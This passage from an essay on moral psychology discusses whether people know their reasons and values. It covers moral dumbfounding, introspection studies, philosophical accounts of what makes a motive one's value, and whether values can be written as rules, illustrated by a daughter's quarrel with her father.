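People sometimes have the opposite difficulty and cannot give a reason for a judgment they are sure of. In 2000 the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described interviews with 31 students at the University of Virginia. In one story they used, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterward. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes other parts of the study, in which the interviewers invited students to drink juice that had been in contact with a sterilized cockroach and to sign away their souls.

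Most students said that what Julie and Mark did was wrong, citing inbreeding or emotional harm. The interviewer replied that the story ruled these out. By the end, 32 percent thought the act was acceptable, up from 20 percent at the start. Many of the rest said they could not explain their view but just knew the act was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding* and took it as evidence that moral judgments come from quick intuitions, with reasons added afterward.

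Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had reasons all along but had stopped mentioning them. In one study, 24 students rated how believable it was that the siblings' relationship would not suffer, and the average was 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. In a second study, 21 of 28 students disapproved of the act. An interviewer told them that no harm had occurred or would occur, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet none of the 21 believed that the siblings or those close to them would escape bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those questioned said they had felt pressured or had thought the rules required them to assume there was no harm.

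In a third study, Royzman and colleagues counted students as dumbfounded only if they believed the act was harmless and thought harmless violations of a norm were acceptable. Only 14 of 53 met both conditions, and four of those had disapproved of the act. After interviews about the inconsistency, one student still counted as dumbfounded.

The psychologist Cillian McHugh and his colleagues think this goes too far. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017) reports that 17 percent of responses in their interviews were admissions of having no reasons. When people answered on a computer instead, 20 percent of a college sample and 16 percent of an online sample selected such an admission. *Reasons or rationalizations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, argues that agreeing with a reason a researcher offers does not show that people judged for that reason. They would also have to mention it unprompted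 and apply it consistently to other cases. Few people passed that test, and some dumbfounding remained. McHugh and colleagues also point out that the interviews that cut the number from four to one put students under pressure to appear consistent. A later paper, *Just wrong?*, found dumbfounding in China, India and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa.

Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but much less common than the original interviews suggested. McHugh's standard is fair but demanding, since people apply even sincere principles unevenly. Royzman's second study matters more for ordinary conversation. If the partner answers each of the daughter's complaints about her father, the daughter may end up saying she doesn't know why she was so angry. That could mean she never knew, or that she lost the argument but still has her reason.

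### When looking for reasons changes the answer

Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's coauthor, later studied what happens when people examine their reasons carefully before they choose. In 1991 he and Jonathan Schooler asked 49 students to rate five strawberry jams that tasters at *Consumer Reports* magazine had ranked from near the top to near the bottom of a long list. The students' ratings had an average correlation with the tasters' ranking of .55 among those who only tasted the jams, and .11 among those who also wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating them.

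A 1993 experiment by Wilson and his colleagues judged choices by the participants' own later satisfaction, because people can disagree with experts without being mistaken about their own taste. Students chose either a reproduction of a well-known painting or a humorous poster to take home. Of those who had first analyzed their reasons, 36 percent took a humorous poster, compared with 5 percent of the others. When the researchers telephoned about three weeks later, the students who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied with their choice. Wilson's explanation is that people temporarily adopt whatever preference their listed reasons support, and that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. For example, it is easier to say what is funny about a picture of a cat than what is good about a Monet.

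These findings have held up in part. The experiments were small, and there is much less evidence for the difference in satisfaction than for the shift in preferences. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found in 2000 that giving reasons again moved people's judgments away from the standard when they rated advertisements, but improved their performance on an analytical task. A bolder idea from the same period, that people choose better among complicated options when something distracts them from thinking, has held up poorly. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues found no such benefit in an experiment with 399 people. So there is little support for a general rule against thinking about one's reasons. The risk is greatest when a preference rests on things that are hard to describe, as affection for a parent does. If the daughter spends Sunday listing what is wrong with her father, she may for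 a few days think less of him than she really does.

### Reports that match people's choices

Much of the evidence against self-knowledge comes from tricks, trivial choices and influences nobody would suspect. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied a more ordinary kind of decision, in which people weigh several features of each option. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, or pairs of movies, with nine features of each option listed in a table. They then reported how much each feature had mattered to them, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices.

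A simple version has two features. Suppose a woman says she gives size a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen a weight of 0.2. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 1.

- Home A is worth (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.78.
- Home B is worth (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1) = 0.60.

She should choose A. If she keeps choosing homes like B, she cares more about kitchens than she says. Not everyone calculates like this. Some people look at a single feature, count all the features they care about equally, or note only which home is better on each one. The full calculation was the best fit for only 40 percent of participants. Earlier researchers assumed everyone used it, so they probably underestimated how well people understood their own choices.

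The average correlation between the reported and the estimated weights was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of movies. Many participants had relied on one feature, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to .75, .82 and .52. People were less good at saying which method they had used. Between 35 and 47 percent described it entirely correctly, compared with about 17 percent expected from guessing. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, the average prediction was .44, and only three predicted .80 or higher.

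The researchers also repeated Nisbett and Bellows's comparison with outsiders. They showed each outsider all of one participant's choices and paid a bonus for working out that person's weights. The outsiders' average correlation was about .63 for homes and .32 for movies, clearly lower than the .80 and .57 of the people who had made the choices. Participants with more experience of renting homes or choosing movies were no more accurate than the others, which suggests that their advantage over outsiders did not come from remembering earlier decisions of the same kind. Participants had probably noticed something about their own thinking while they were choosing.

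The conditions were favorable, so results may be worse elsewhere. The features were listed in a table, little was at stake, and people were instructed to pay attention to how they were choosing. In a student thesis on food choice, Farber (2026) found that for only 12.9 percent of 471 participants, the feature they named as most important matched the one estimated from their choices. Picking one of the nine features at random would produce a match 11 percent of the time. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues used 100 because they had found in simulations that they needed many more than 27. The estimates may therefore have been wrong for some participants who were right about themselves.

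### What the daughter can tell her partner

These results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be right about their reasons when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, like the size of a home but unlike the position of a stocking. They also accepted that people know more about their own feelings and plans than observers do. But they were too pessimistic about deliberate choices, where people's reports contain information that a well-informed observer lacks.

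If the daughter compared staying at her parents' house with booking a hotel and says that quiet mattered more to her than money, her partner should generally believe her. Her partner should also generally believe her if she says "I was hurt". Her explanation "I shouted because I slept badly" may be true, but it is much weaker evidence, because anyone who knew about the bad night could have said it.

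Anyone relying on her memory of what she used to think should be particularly cautious. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which writing essays against their own opinions changed people's minds. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new view. If the quarrel has changed how the daughter feels about her father, she may sincerely say on Sunday that she has always felt this way.

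Her partner also can't tell whether her report is accurate from how she gives it. People defended photographs that had been swapped for the ones they chose as confidently as they defended their real choices, and in the studies by Morris and colleagues, questionnaires about how well people understood themselves did not predict whose reports were accurate. It would help more to ask her about a particular moment soon after it happened, without first suggesting an answer. For instance, her partner could ask what she thought her father meant by the question when he asked it.

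## Which of a person's conflicting motives are their values

Suppose the daughter remembered everything and answered every question honestly, giving her partner a complete list of what moved her on Saturday. She wanted a peaceful dinner, and she wanted her father to stop talking, admit that he had slighted her and treat her as an adult. For a moment, she also wanted to hurt him. The list would explain the outburst, but it wouldn't show which of these motives express her values. Neither her strongest motive at dinner nor the one she declared on Thursday is necessarily one she cares about in a way that has authority for her.

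### The desires a person wants to act on

In a 1971 paper reprinted in the anthology *Free Will* (Watson 1982), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested that some of a person's desires are more truly their own because the person wants to be moved by them. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire.

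Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving is like. The doctor wants to crave the drug, but he doesn't want the craving to make him take it. So wanting to have a desire is different from wanting it to be the one that leads to action. Frankfurt is interested in the second kind of wanting, which he calls a second-order *volition*.

Frankfurt then compares addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. One hates his addiction and always fights it, but fails. Because he wants his desire to abstain to win, he can meaningfully say that the craving is a force other than his own, although nobody else put it there. Another addict takes the drug without caring which of his desires wins. Frankfurt calls him a *wanton*, and thinks that animals and very young children are wantons too. There could also be an addict who has made the craving his own, because he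 is delighted with his condition and would revive the craving if it faded.

If the daughter wanted to act on her wish for peace, her shouting resembles the unwilling addict's drug-taking, except that she could probably have resisted. Frankfurt observes that some people act out of nastiness when they want to be kind. His view is attractive because it lets her determine which motive counts as her value. She doesn't need a moral theory or even good reasons, since Frankfurt allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously.

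But a second-order volition is itself a desire, and she may have desires about it too. Perhaps she wants to act on her wish for peace, but also wishes she were less eager to smooth things over, and on some days finds that second wish childish. If a desire needs a higher desire to make it hers, the higher one seems to need another above it, and so on without end.

Frankfurt answers that a decisive commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to concentrate on his work has no reason to ask whether he wants to want this. That seems true, but it helps only people without reservations. Frankfurt accepts that someone with an unresolved conflict among their second-order desires may have no second-order volition at all, and the daughter could easily be in that position.

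Watson also objects that if a decisive commitment is what makes a desire someone's own, people could just as well commit themselves to a course of action, and the hierarchy of desires would be unnecessary. He adds that the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned to like their lives, might act on the very desires they want to act on. He admits in a footnote that this problem also affects his own theory.

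### What a person judges worth having

Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) treats a person's values as a matter of judgment, and gives two examples of people who want something without valuing it. A mother has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Each wants to do something they see no good in, not even a small good that other considerations outweigh.

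Another pair of examples shows how to tell a rejected desire from an outweighed value. One man chooses celibacy because he thinks it will make his life most fulfilling, though he also sees some value in sex. Another thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. The first man gives up something he values, even if he gains more than he loses, whereas the second sees no loss in leaving his desire unsatisfied.

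The daughter's partner could ask her what she would have lost by keeping quiet. She probably wouldn't count a missed chance to hurt her father as a loss, so her wish to hurt him resembles the squash player's urge. But if keeping quiet let him treat her like a teenager for another year, she might count that as a real loss, even if the peace was worth it.

Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as "definitive of the good, fulfilling, and defensible life". He concedes that few people have a coherent plan of life, but thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they are willing to defend. Calm matters because a desire can influence a person's judgment while it lasts. If the daughter thought peace was worthless only while she was shouting, that judgment doesn't show what she values.

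This test can also count against the motive she declared. Watson describes someone who feels guilty at the thought of moving away from their family, but only because of their upbringing. When they consider what they ought to do, they find no reason to stay. Such a feeling is easy to mistake for a value because people express it in moral language. If the daughter wants peace only because her parents taught her that good daughters don't argue, and she sees nothing else in favor of it, Watson would not call peace one of her values, however sincerely she declared it.

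Watson can also explain why values have more authority than desires. People can disown any desire, but they can disown a value only by judging it from the standpoint of other values that they keep. Someone who rejected all their values at once would have no standpoint from which to reject them.

According to Speaks, Velleman replied to Watson that people can be alienated from their values too. A lawyer might sincerely judge that professional success is part of a good life, and be able to defend this when she is calm, yet feel that the standard is her mother's and that she is only applying it. Watson can say that she must be judging the standard by some other value, such as independence, but then judging something good is not enough to make it fully her own.

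In a 1987 paper, Watson conceded a problem in the other direction. People sometimes do something wholeheartedly because it is fun or thrilling, without thinking it best and without any regret. Unlike the squash player, who is estranged from his urge, they don't seem estranged from what they are doing. So what people stand behind can differ from what they judge best, even when they aren't angry, addicted or confused.

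### Policies about what counts as a reason

Bratman tried to solve both problems with the idea he had used to explain intention. People make plans for particular occasions, such as flying home on Sunday, and they also adopt general policies, such as never driving after drinking. In work from around 2000, he argued that some policies settle which of a person's own desires they will treat as reasons when deciding what to do, and how much weight those desires will get. For example, a man who often craves revenge may have a policy of giving the craving no weight. He still feels it, but when he considers whether to write an angry letter, he doesn't count hurting the recipient as an advantage.

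These policies differ from the competing desires because, like intentions, they have to be consistent with one another. The daughter can't rationally have one policy of ignoring her wish for revenge and another of indulging it. A policy also connects what she does on one visit with what she does on the next. Bratman thinks it represents where she stands for this reason, since such policies are part of what makes her life coherent over time.

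Policies can also settle questions that judgments of value leave open. The daughter may think that closeness to her parents and independence from them are both good, and that sensible people balance them differently. That judgment doesn't determine how often she should visit or how much interference she should put up with. If she has decided to give independence considerable weight, and has turned down her father's money and his offers to call her boss, independence is one of her values in a way that it isn't for a sister who agrees with her about everything else but made the opposite choice.

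If the daughter lapses but returns on Sunday to her policy of ignoring the wish to hurt her father, the lapse doesn't show that she never had the policy. A policy should be visible in how she plans and deliberates over several months, so her partner has some evidence of whether she has one.

But a person can be stuck with a policy, just as they can be stuck with a desire. Suppose the daughter adopted a policy at age ten of treating her father's displeasure as a reason to give in. It has since shaped her choice of college, job and partner, so it organizes her life well, yet she may feel that it isn't hers at all. Bratman adds that a person must be satisfied with a policy, in the sense that none of their other policies challenges it. That rules out some of these cases, but someone whose family has thoroughly intimidated her may have no rival policy. Other people have never settled how much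 weight to give their desires. If the daughter is one of them, she has no relevant policy, but it would be strange to conclude that she values neither peace nor her father's respect.

### What a better-informed person would want

So far, the answer has depended on what the daughter wants, judges or has decided as she is now. But she may know too little for that to settle the matter. She may never, for example, have seriously imagined what ten more years of polite silence would be like. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that define value by the attitudes people would have in better conditions.

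The American philosopher David Lewis gives the simpler definition. In Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of his part of the discussion, something is a value exactly when people like us would come to value it in ideal circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*, he follows Frankfurt in treating valuing as desiring to desire, and his ideal condition is "full imaginative acquaintance", which means imagining the thing vividly and accurately enough to know what it would be like.

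The daughter might imagine a weekend without quarrels, including her mother's relief, the remarks she lets pass and the drive home. She might then imagine a weekend on which her father asks about her job and listens to the answer. On Lewis's account, whatever she would want to want while fully imagining it is a value, at least if other people like her would agree, since he defines value by what "we" would be disposed to value. He concedes that this comes "too close for comfort" to making values depend on the dispositions people happen to have.

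Smith defines value by reason instead of imagination. Smith (2009) summarizes the view he developed in the 1989 discussion and in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*: to judge something desirable is to believe that one would want it if one were fully rational, meaning immune to rational criticism. The desires that count are those this fully rational self would have for the actual person in their actual circumstances. In 1995 Smith used Watson's squash player to show why. A fully rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the real player is furious and might hit the man if he got that close, so his rational self would want him to leave the court. Similarly, a perfectly calm daughter might answer her father's question gracefully, but want the actual daughter, after three glasses of wine, to go and help in the kitchen.

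Both views explain how people can discover their values and be wrong about them. Smith's also explains why someone may value a thing and feel no pull toward it. In the 1989 discussion, he quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on people who see all the good they could do but, through tiredness, illness or despair, lack the will to do it. Smith counts them as irrational to the extent that such a condition interferes, but they still value what they fail to pursue. So if the daughter feels no wish to call her mother on Sunday evening, that is weak evidence that she doesn't value the relationship, because she may just be exhausted.

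Nobody, however, is in the ideal condition, and it may be impossible to reach. Twenty yes-or-no decisions produce more than a million possible lives, and a full comparison would have to include how each one feels to the person living it. The philosopher David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one could do this even with unlimited time, because the experience of some lives depends on not knowing about the others. An Amish farmer who has never considered living differently has an experience that a person who remembers a thousand other lives can't have. Making the person forget each life before trying the next doesn't solve the problem, because they would eventually have to remember all the lives to compare them.

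Connie Rosati added in 1995 that anyone who had absorbed so much would be a very different person. The daughter could reasonably ask why that person's preferences should have authority over her.

Lewis partly answers this by suggesting that different goods may require different conditions for imagining them fully, and that it may be impossible to imagine some of them together. The daughter would then not have to imagine everything at once. She could find that she values peace when she imagines peace, and respect when she imagines respect. But she would have no point of view from which to rank them, and at dinner she had to choose which one to give up. Smith can reply that she needs only a *belief* about what she would want if she were fully rational, and that people form such beliefs on limited evidence all the time. That saves the theory as an account of what she is thinking when she judges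 something desirable, but it doesn't help her much to find out whether she is right.

A more modest version seems usable. She can spend an hour on a quiet day imagining three or four ways the next few years with her parents could go, rather than comparing a million lives, which she can't do. What she wants afterward is probably better evidence of her values than what she said on Thursday, when she was thinking only about one weekend.

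### Huckleberry Finn

Most of these theories give a special place to what people endorse on reflection, but when a motive conflicts with someone's considered judgment, the judgment doesn't always show what they value. The best-known example comes from Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he knows, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He feels so guilty that he decides to turn Jim in, and he paddles off to do it. Two armed men stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, finds that he can't, and says that the man is white. Afterward he is ashamed of his weakness.

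By the ordinary definition, Huck shows weakness of will, since he acts against his better judgment. But almost every reader thinks he did the right thing and deserves some credit for it. In her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*, the philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that these readers are right. During their weeks on the raft, Huck has talked with Jim, seen his hopes and fears, and come to respond to him as a person, though he has never concluded that this makes slavery wrong. Jim's humanity is a good reason not to betray him, and it moves Huck even though Huck would not offer it as a reason. Arpaly therefore doesn't think Huck acted on a blind impulse that happened to turn out well. She calls such cases *inverse akrasia*.

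Huck's concern for Jim has grown over time, changes with what Jim says and does, and shows in how he treats Jim every day. Huck also reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, so he would have counted the betrayal as a loss. The simple rule implies that he nonetheless values the property rights of Jim's owner, and that his concern for Jim is like the mother's urge at the bath, which comes from nowhere and fits nothing else about her. His case is enough to refute the claim that a person's declared judgment *always* determines what they value, though it doesn't show how often the judgment fails to do so.

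Watson could keep the rule by saying that Huck's belief about slavery is only acculturation, like the guilt of the person who can't leave home. But that person, when calm, sees no justification for the guilt, whereas Huck would calmly defend his belief because he knows no other view. If Watson sets the belief aside anyway, he can no longer identify people's values by what they would put forward in a cool moment.

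Another of Arpaly's cases, from a 2000 article, is closer to the daughter's. A student called Emily judges that she ought to get a doctorate in chemistry. As the program goes on, she becomes restless, sad and unmotivated, and one day she quits on impulse, against her own judgment. Arpaly supposes that Emily's unhappiness was a response to real features of the program that made it wrong for her, given her other wants and beliefs, though she had never put these together. If so, quitting was more rational than staying. The daughter has also left a degree unfinished. If she tells her father every year that she should go back, and every year finds that the deadline has passed, he may be wrong to conclude that she is lazy.

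Arpaly writes mainly about when people deserve praise and when they act rationally, which doesn't by itself establish that an undeclared motive is a *value*. A critic can accept that Huck acted well but deny that he acted on his values, on the view that his heart was better than they were. The critic can also point out that many of the motives people disown are as bad as those people think. A man who believes in equality and is often curt with foreign colleagues shouldn't conclude that his curtness reveals what he really cares about, though it may reveal something he needs to correct. Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder proposed in 1999 that a motive reflects more of a person the better it fits with the rest of their desires and beliefs. That helps to distinguish Huck's concern from a passing urge, but a prejudice can also fit well with a person's other desires and beliefs.

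The daughter's partner therefore can't dismiss her wish for her father's respect just because she left it out on Thursday, or even because she denies it on Sunday. Her partner would have to check whether the wish appears in other parts of her life, whether it eases when her father trusts her, and whether she would feel a loss if she gave it up. If all three are true, the wish is more like Huck's concern for Jim than like the urge to use the racquet.

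### Which impulse observers call the true self

Readers may side with Huck so easily because they already know that slavery is wrong. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people are more likely to see someone's "true self", the deepest part of who they are, in behavior they consider good than in behavior they consider bad. In one of their cases, a Christian man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to see the attraction as part of his true self, while conservatives were more inclined to see the belief that way.

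Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three original studies with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about 12 people whose behavior had changed. Four had changed for the better, four for the worse, and four in a neutral way, such as a switch between dogs and cats. Participants decided whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.1 of the bad ones and 1.5 of the neutral ones. By the researchers' measure, the effect was about half as large as in the original study.

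It also varied a great deal between cases.

| Change concerning | Good change: true self | Bad change: true self |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% |
| Being a parent | 72% | 63% |
| Being a romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Being a boss | 44% | 59% |

Of the two cases about close relationships, which are the most like the daughter's, one showed a small effect and the other showed no clear effect. The pattern was reversed in the case about the boss. So observers tend to see people as good deep down, but not always, and many participants saw a bad change as authentic.

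In the second study, liberals and conservatives rated changes that the two groups judge differently, such as becoming religious or starting to support the environment. They used a scale from 1 to 9 to rate how far each change showed the true self emerging. Conservatives gave changes in a conservative direction an average of 6.6, while liberals gave them 4.9. For changes in a liberal direction, liberals averaged 6.1 and conservatives 5.6. This effect was much larger than in the original study, possibly because American politics had become more divided by 2022.

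The same bias affects what observers think a person values. Earlier research found that observers' own moral views influence whether they say that someone values something or has shown weakness of will. In five experiments, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) traced this and other earlier findings to people's belief that the true self is good.

Joshua Knobe, who took part in both projects, thinks this undermines the usual argument for Frankfurt's view. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe 2024) describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people say the craving is not part of her true self. In a second version, Sandra feels a strong aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it to fit in with her friends. People now tend to say the aversion is part of her true self, although she rejects it just as she rejected the craving. To remove the moral difference,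 Knobe imagines a student who keeps staying up to read about one subject while judging that she ought to focus on another. According to Knobe, most people think the student's true self is drawn to the subject she stays up to read about.

Knobe gives no figures for these cases, and what people say about Sandra can't settle what she values. Frankfurt could answer that people are confusing the authentic with the admirable. But philosophers rely on reactions to examples too, and the example of the unwilling addict may seem more convincing than it should because readers disapprove of drugs. Huck's case has the same weakness. If a boy from an abolitionist family helped slave catchers against his own judgment because he had grown fond of them, few readers would say his fondness showed his true values. Emily's case is less open to this objection, since there is nothing morally wrong with chemistry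 or with leaving it.

The daughter's partner has to be careful for the same reason. A partner who believes in family harmony will be inclined to say that her words on Thursday reflected her real values, while one who thinks she has put up with her father for too long will be inclined to say this of her words at dinner. It may help the partner to imagine the same two motives in someone whose cause they dislike and see whether they would reach the same conclusion.

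### Verdicts on the visit

The table applies each view to the weekend. The last row extends Arpaly's argument from praise and rationality to values.

| View | Her values are | Verdict on the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | The desires she wants to act on | Peace, if she was wholehearted about it. If she also wanted to be someone who answers back, there may be no verdict. |
| Watson | What she judges worthwhile when calm and honest with herself | Peace and her father's respect, if she would defend both. Hurting him is like the squash player's urge. |
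| Bratman | What she has a settled policy of treating as a reason | Peace, if she plans around it. Respect, if she regularly gives it weight elsewhere. |
| Lewis | What she would want to want if she fully imagined it | Possibly both, with no ranking between them. |
| Smith | What she would want for herself if she were fully rational | Uncertain, but perhaps that she leave the table and raise the subject the next morning. |
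| Arpaly | What she steadily cares about and responds to, even if she doesn't endorse it | Her father's respect may be a value even if she denies it. |

Philosophers disagree mainly about whether what the daughter says about her values settles what they are. Suppose she says on a calm day that she doesn't care whether her father respects her, but wondering whether he does still hurts every time. Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman would mostly accept her denial if she isn't deceiving herself and her plans are consistent with it. Lewis and Smith would ask whether she would still say so if she had imagined his respect more fully or reasoned better. On Arpaly's approach, the repeated hurt could outweigh what she says.

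Frankfurt and Watson would disagree about a woman who thinks her father's respect is worth having but wishes she could stop wanting it. Watson would count his respect among her values, even though she finds it painful to want. Frankfurt would say she has disowned the desire for it, so if she acts on that desire the next time she sees him, she will be acting against the will she wants to have.

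## Why values resist being written as rules

Suppose the daughter now understands her own motives, is sure that she values peace with her parents, and never loses her temper. She might still be unable to write this value down for someone else. Codifying a value means stating it in rules that someone could apply correctly without already sharing that value. Imagine she has to write instructions for a conscientious stranger who will take her place on the next visit and follow them exactly.

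### A rule for getting along with one's parents

Her first attempt is "Do whatever avoids a quarrel." The table shows how she revises it as she thinks of new cases.

| Rule | What the stranger does | What she adds |
|---|---|---|
| Do whatever avoids a quarrel. | Her father asks about the degree. The stranger tells him she has enrolled again, and he is delighted. | "Don't lie." |
| The same, without lying. | Her father wants her to move back to her hometown. The stranger agrees, and gives up her apartment so that it won't be a lie. | "Don't give up decisions that are mine to make." |
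| The same, keeping her own decisions. | Her father mocks her mother until she cries. The stranger passes the potatoes. | "Speak up if one of them is being cruel." |
| The same, objecting to cruelty. | Her parents offer her the money they had promised her brother for his training. The stranger thanks them. | "Don't gain at my brother's expense." |

The last version still has gaps. Suppose her mother asks whether her brother is in debt. He is, and he has begged the daughter not to tell anyone. The stranger isn't allowed to lie or harm the brother, and refusing to answer would start a quarrel. The instructions don't rank these concerns. They also contain phrases such as "cruel" and "mine to make", which the stranger can't apply without knowing, for example, where the daughter would draw the line between cruelty and the teasing her mother enjoys.

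### Exactness and exceptions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (in a part one edition titles *Happiness as the Goal of Human Life*), Aristotle observes that wealth has destroyed some people and courage others, so general claims about what is good are true only for the most part. He thinks educated people look for as much precision as a subject allows, and don't demand rigorous proofs from an orator.

In a later chapter, *Of equity*, Aristotle applies this to law. Lawmakers have to speak in general terms, so they settle for what is right in most cases, knowing it will be wrong in some. When such a case comes up, a fair-minded person corrects the law by deciding as the lawmaker would have if he had thought of the case. Aristotle compares this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit each stone. He attributes the defect to the variety of human action rather than to the law or the lawmaker,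 so better drafting would not remove it.

The daughter could add, "In any other case, do what I would have wanted." Her partner could follow that instruction fairly well, but the stranger couldn't, because following it requires the knowledge the rules were supposed to supply.

Rigid rules do help prevent what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* calls special pleading, in which people who may correct a rule whenever it seems wrong correct it in their own favor. At the dinner table, the daughter could easily have persuaded herself that Saturday was an exception, so "Never discuss the degree at dinner" may be a good resolution. But it is a poor statement of what she cares about, since on some evenings she would want to discuss it.

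### Duties without a ranking

Perhaps she should list what matters and leave the final decision open. The British philosopher W. D. Ross did this for morality in 1930. His list includes keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude, being just, helping others and not harming them. Each always counts in favor of an act, but any of them can be outweighed. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch should break the promise to help the victim of a car accident, even though the promise still counts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross did not think it useful to look for principles without exceptions about what to do overall.

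In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argues that nobody can rank a person's concerns in advance for every situation. He describes someone who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend. The person's concern for the friend and knowledge that the friend is in trouble explain the decision. But other facts, such as a promise to the host, could have moved the same person. McDowell thinks a good person shows their understanding of how to live by which fact stands out to them.

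McDowell thinks even kindness involves this kind of judgment, because a kind person has to notice when someone's rights matter more than someone else's feelings. The daughter's parents may be hurt if she refuses her brother's money, but she sees that their promise to him matters more. The stranger, who has only a general tendency to be gentle, does not see this.

McDowell argues that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically seems wrong to its author. The author need not have changed their mind. The daughter who read about the potatoes, for instance, had always cared about her mother's dignity but hadn't thought to mention it.

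McDowell argues that her judgments can be consistent without following a principle, even one she can't state. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A man told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008, and insists that he is doing the same as before. Everything he had written up to 1000 fits both his way of continuing and ours. McDowell says that when we trust people to continue as we would, we rely on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing, not on evidence of a mechanism inside them that guarantees it. If arithmetic depends on this shared sense, judgments about kindness can also be consistent without a principle that anyone could formulate.

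This removes one reason for thinking a code must exist, but it doesn't show that there is none. "Add 2" is an excellent rule, and the stranger could follow it. The case against codifying values therefore rests mainly on the counterexamples, which make it doubtful that a short code will ever work but can't rule out a very long one.

### Considerations that change sides

Ross at least lets the daughter write down which features of an act count in its favor. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on particularism, thinks even this is a mistake. An act being illegal is usually a reason against it, but it can be a reason *for* it if the point is to protest the law. Wiping a sweating man's brow is considerate, but if he is sweating because he is torturing someone, Dancy thinks the man's discomfort gives nobody any reason to wipe it, not even one that stronger reasons outweigh.

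If a joke would make her father laugh, that is normally a reason for a daughter to tell it. But if the joke humiliates her mother, her father's laughter makes it worse.

A defender of rules can add conditions. For example, a promise gives a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral or someone extracted the promise by force. Dancy replies that this process has no obvious stopping point. He also thinks it confuses reasons with the conditions that allow them to be reasons. If I promised freely, my reason to act is the promise, and the fact that nobody forced me only allows the promise to be a reason.

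Such a list could grow quickly. Suppose the daughter cares about ten features that an act either has or lacks. She can describe her values with ten weights if each feature always counts the same way, but she may need up to 1,023 if a feature's effect can depend on which of the others are present.

She probably needs far fewer, because context can matter in a regular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Immanuel Kant, who held that promoting someone's happiness counts in favor of an act only when it is consistent with the moral law. The daughter's rule about jokes may need only one exception, for jokes at someone's expense. Dancy's examples are good evidence against simple lists, but they don't show that her judgments follow no pattern.

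### Must there be a pattern?

The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that there must be a pattern in which acts are right. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2024), a reprint of their chapter from 2000, begins with someone who learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result. Each change of mind responds to a fact that one can describe without moral words.

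Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the rest of their argument before criticizing it:

1. People learn a word such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
3. They could not do this if cruel acts had nothing in common that one could describe in nonmoral terms.
4. So cruel acts must share some pattern, though it may be a complicated list of alternatives.

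Tsu's objections mostly concern the third step. If the pattern is simple enough to learn, it is odd that nobody has stated it. People may also learn a word by comparing new cases with typical ones instead of finding a feature that all cases share. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognize that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Speakers also use "jade" consistently for two minerals with different chemical compositions.

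In Tsu's most interesting example, a man no longer young puts on a colorful costume and dances for his aged parents. Chinese observers would see this as filial piety. An outsider might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why anyone calls them pious. To apply the concept correctly to a new case, the outsider would have to learn what the dancing means to the people who admire it.

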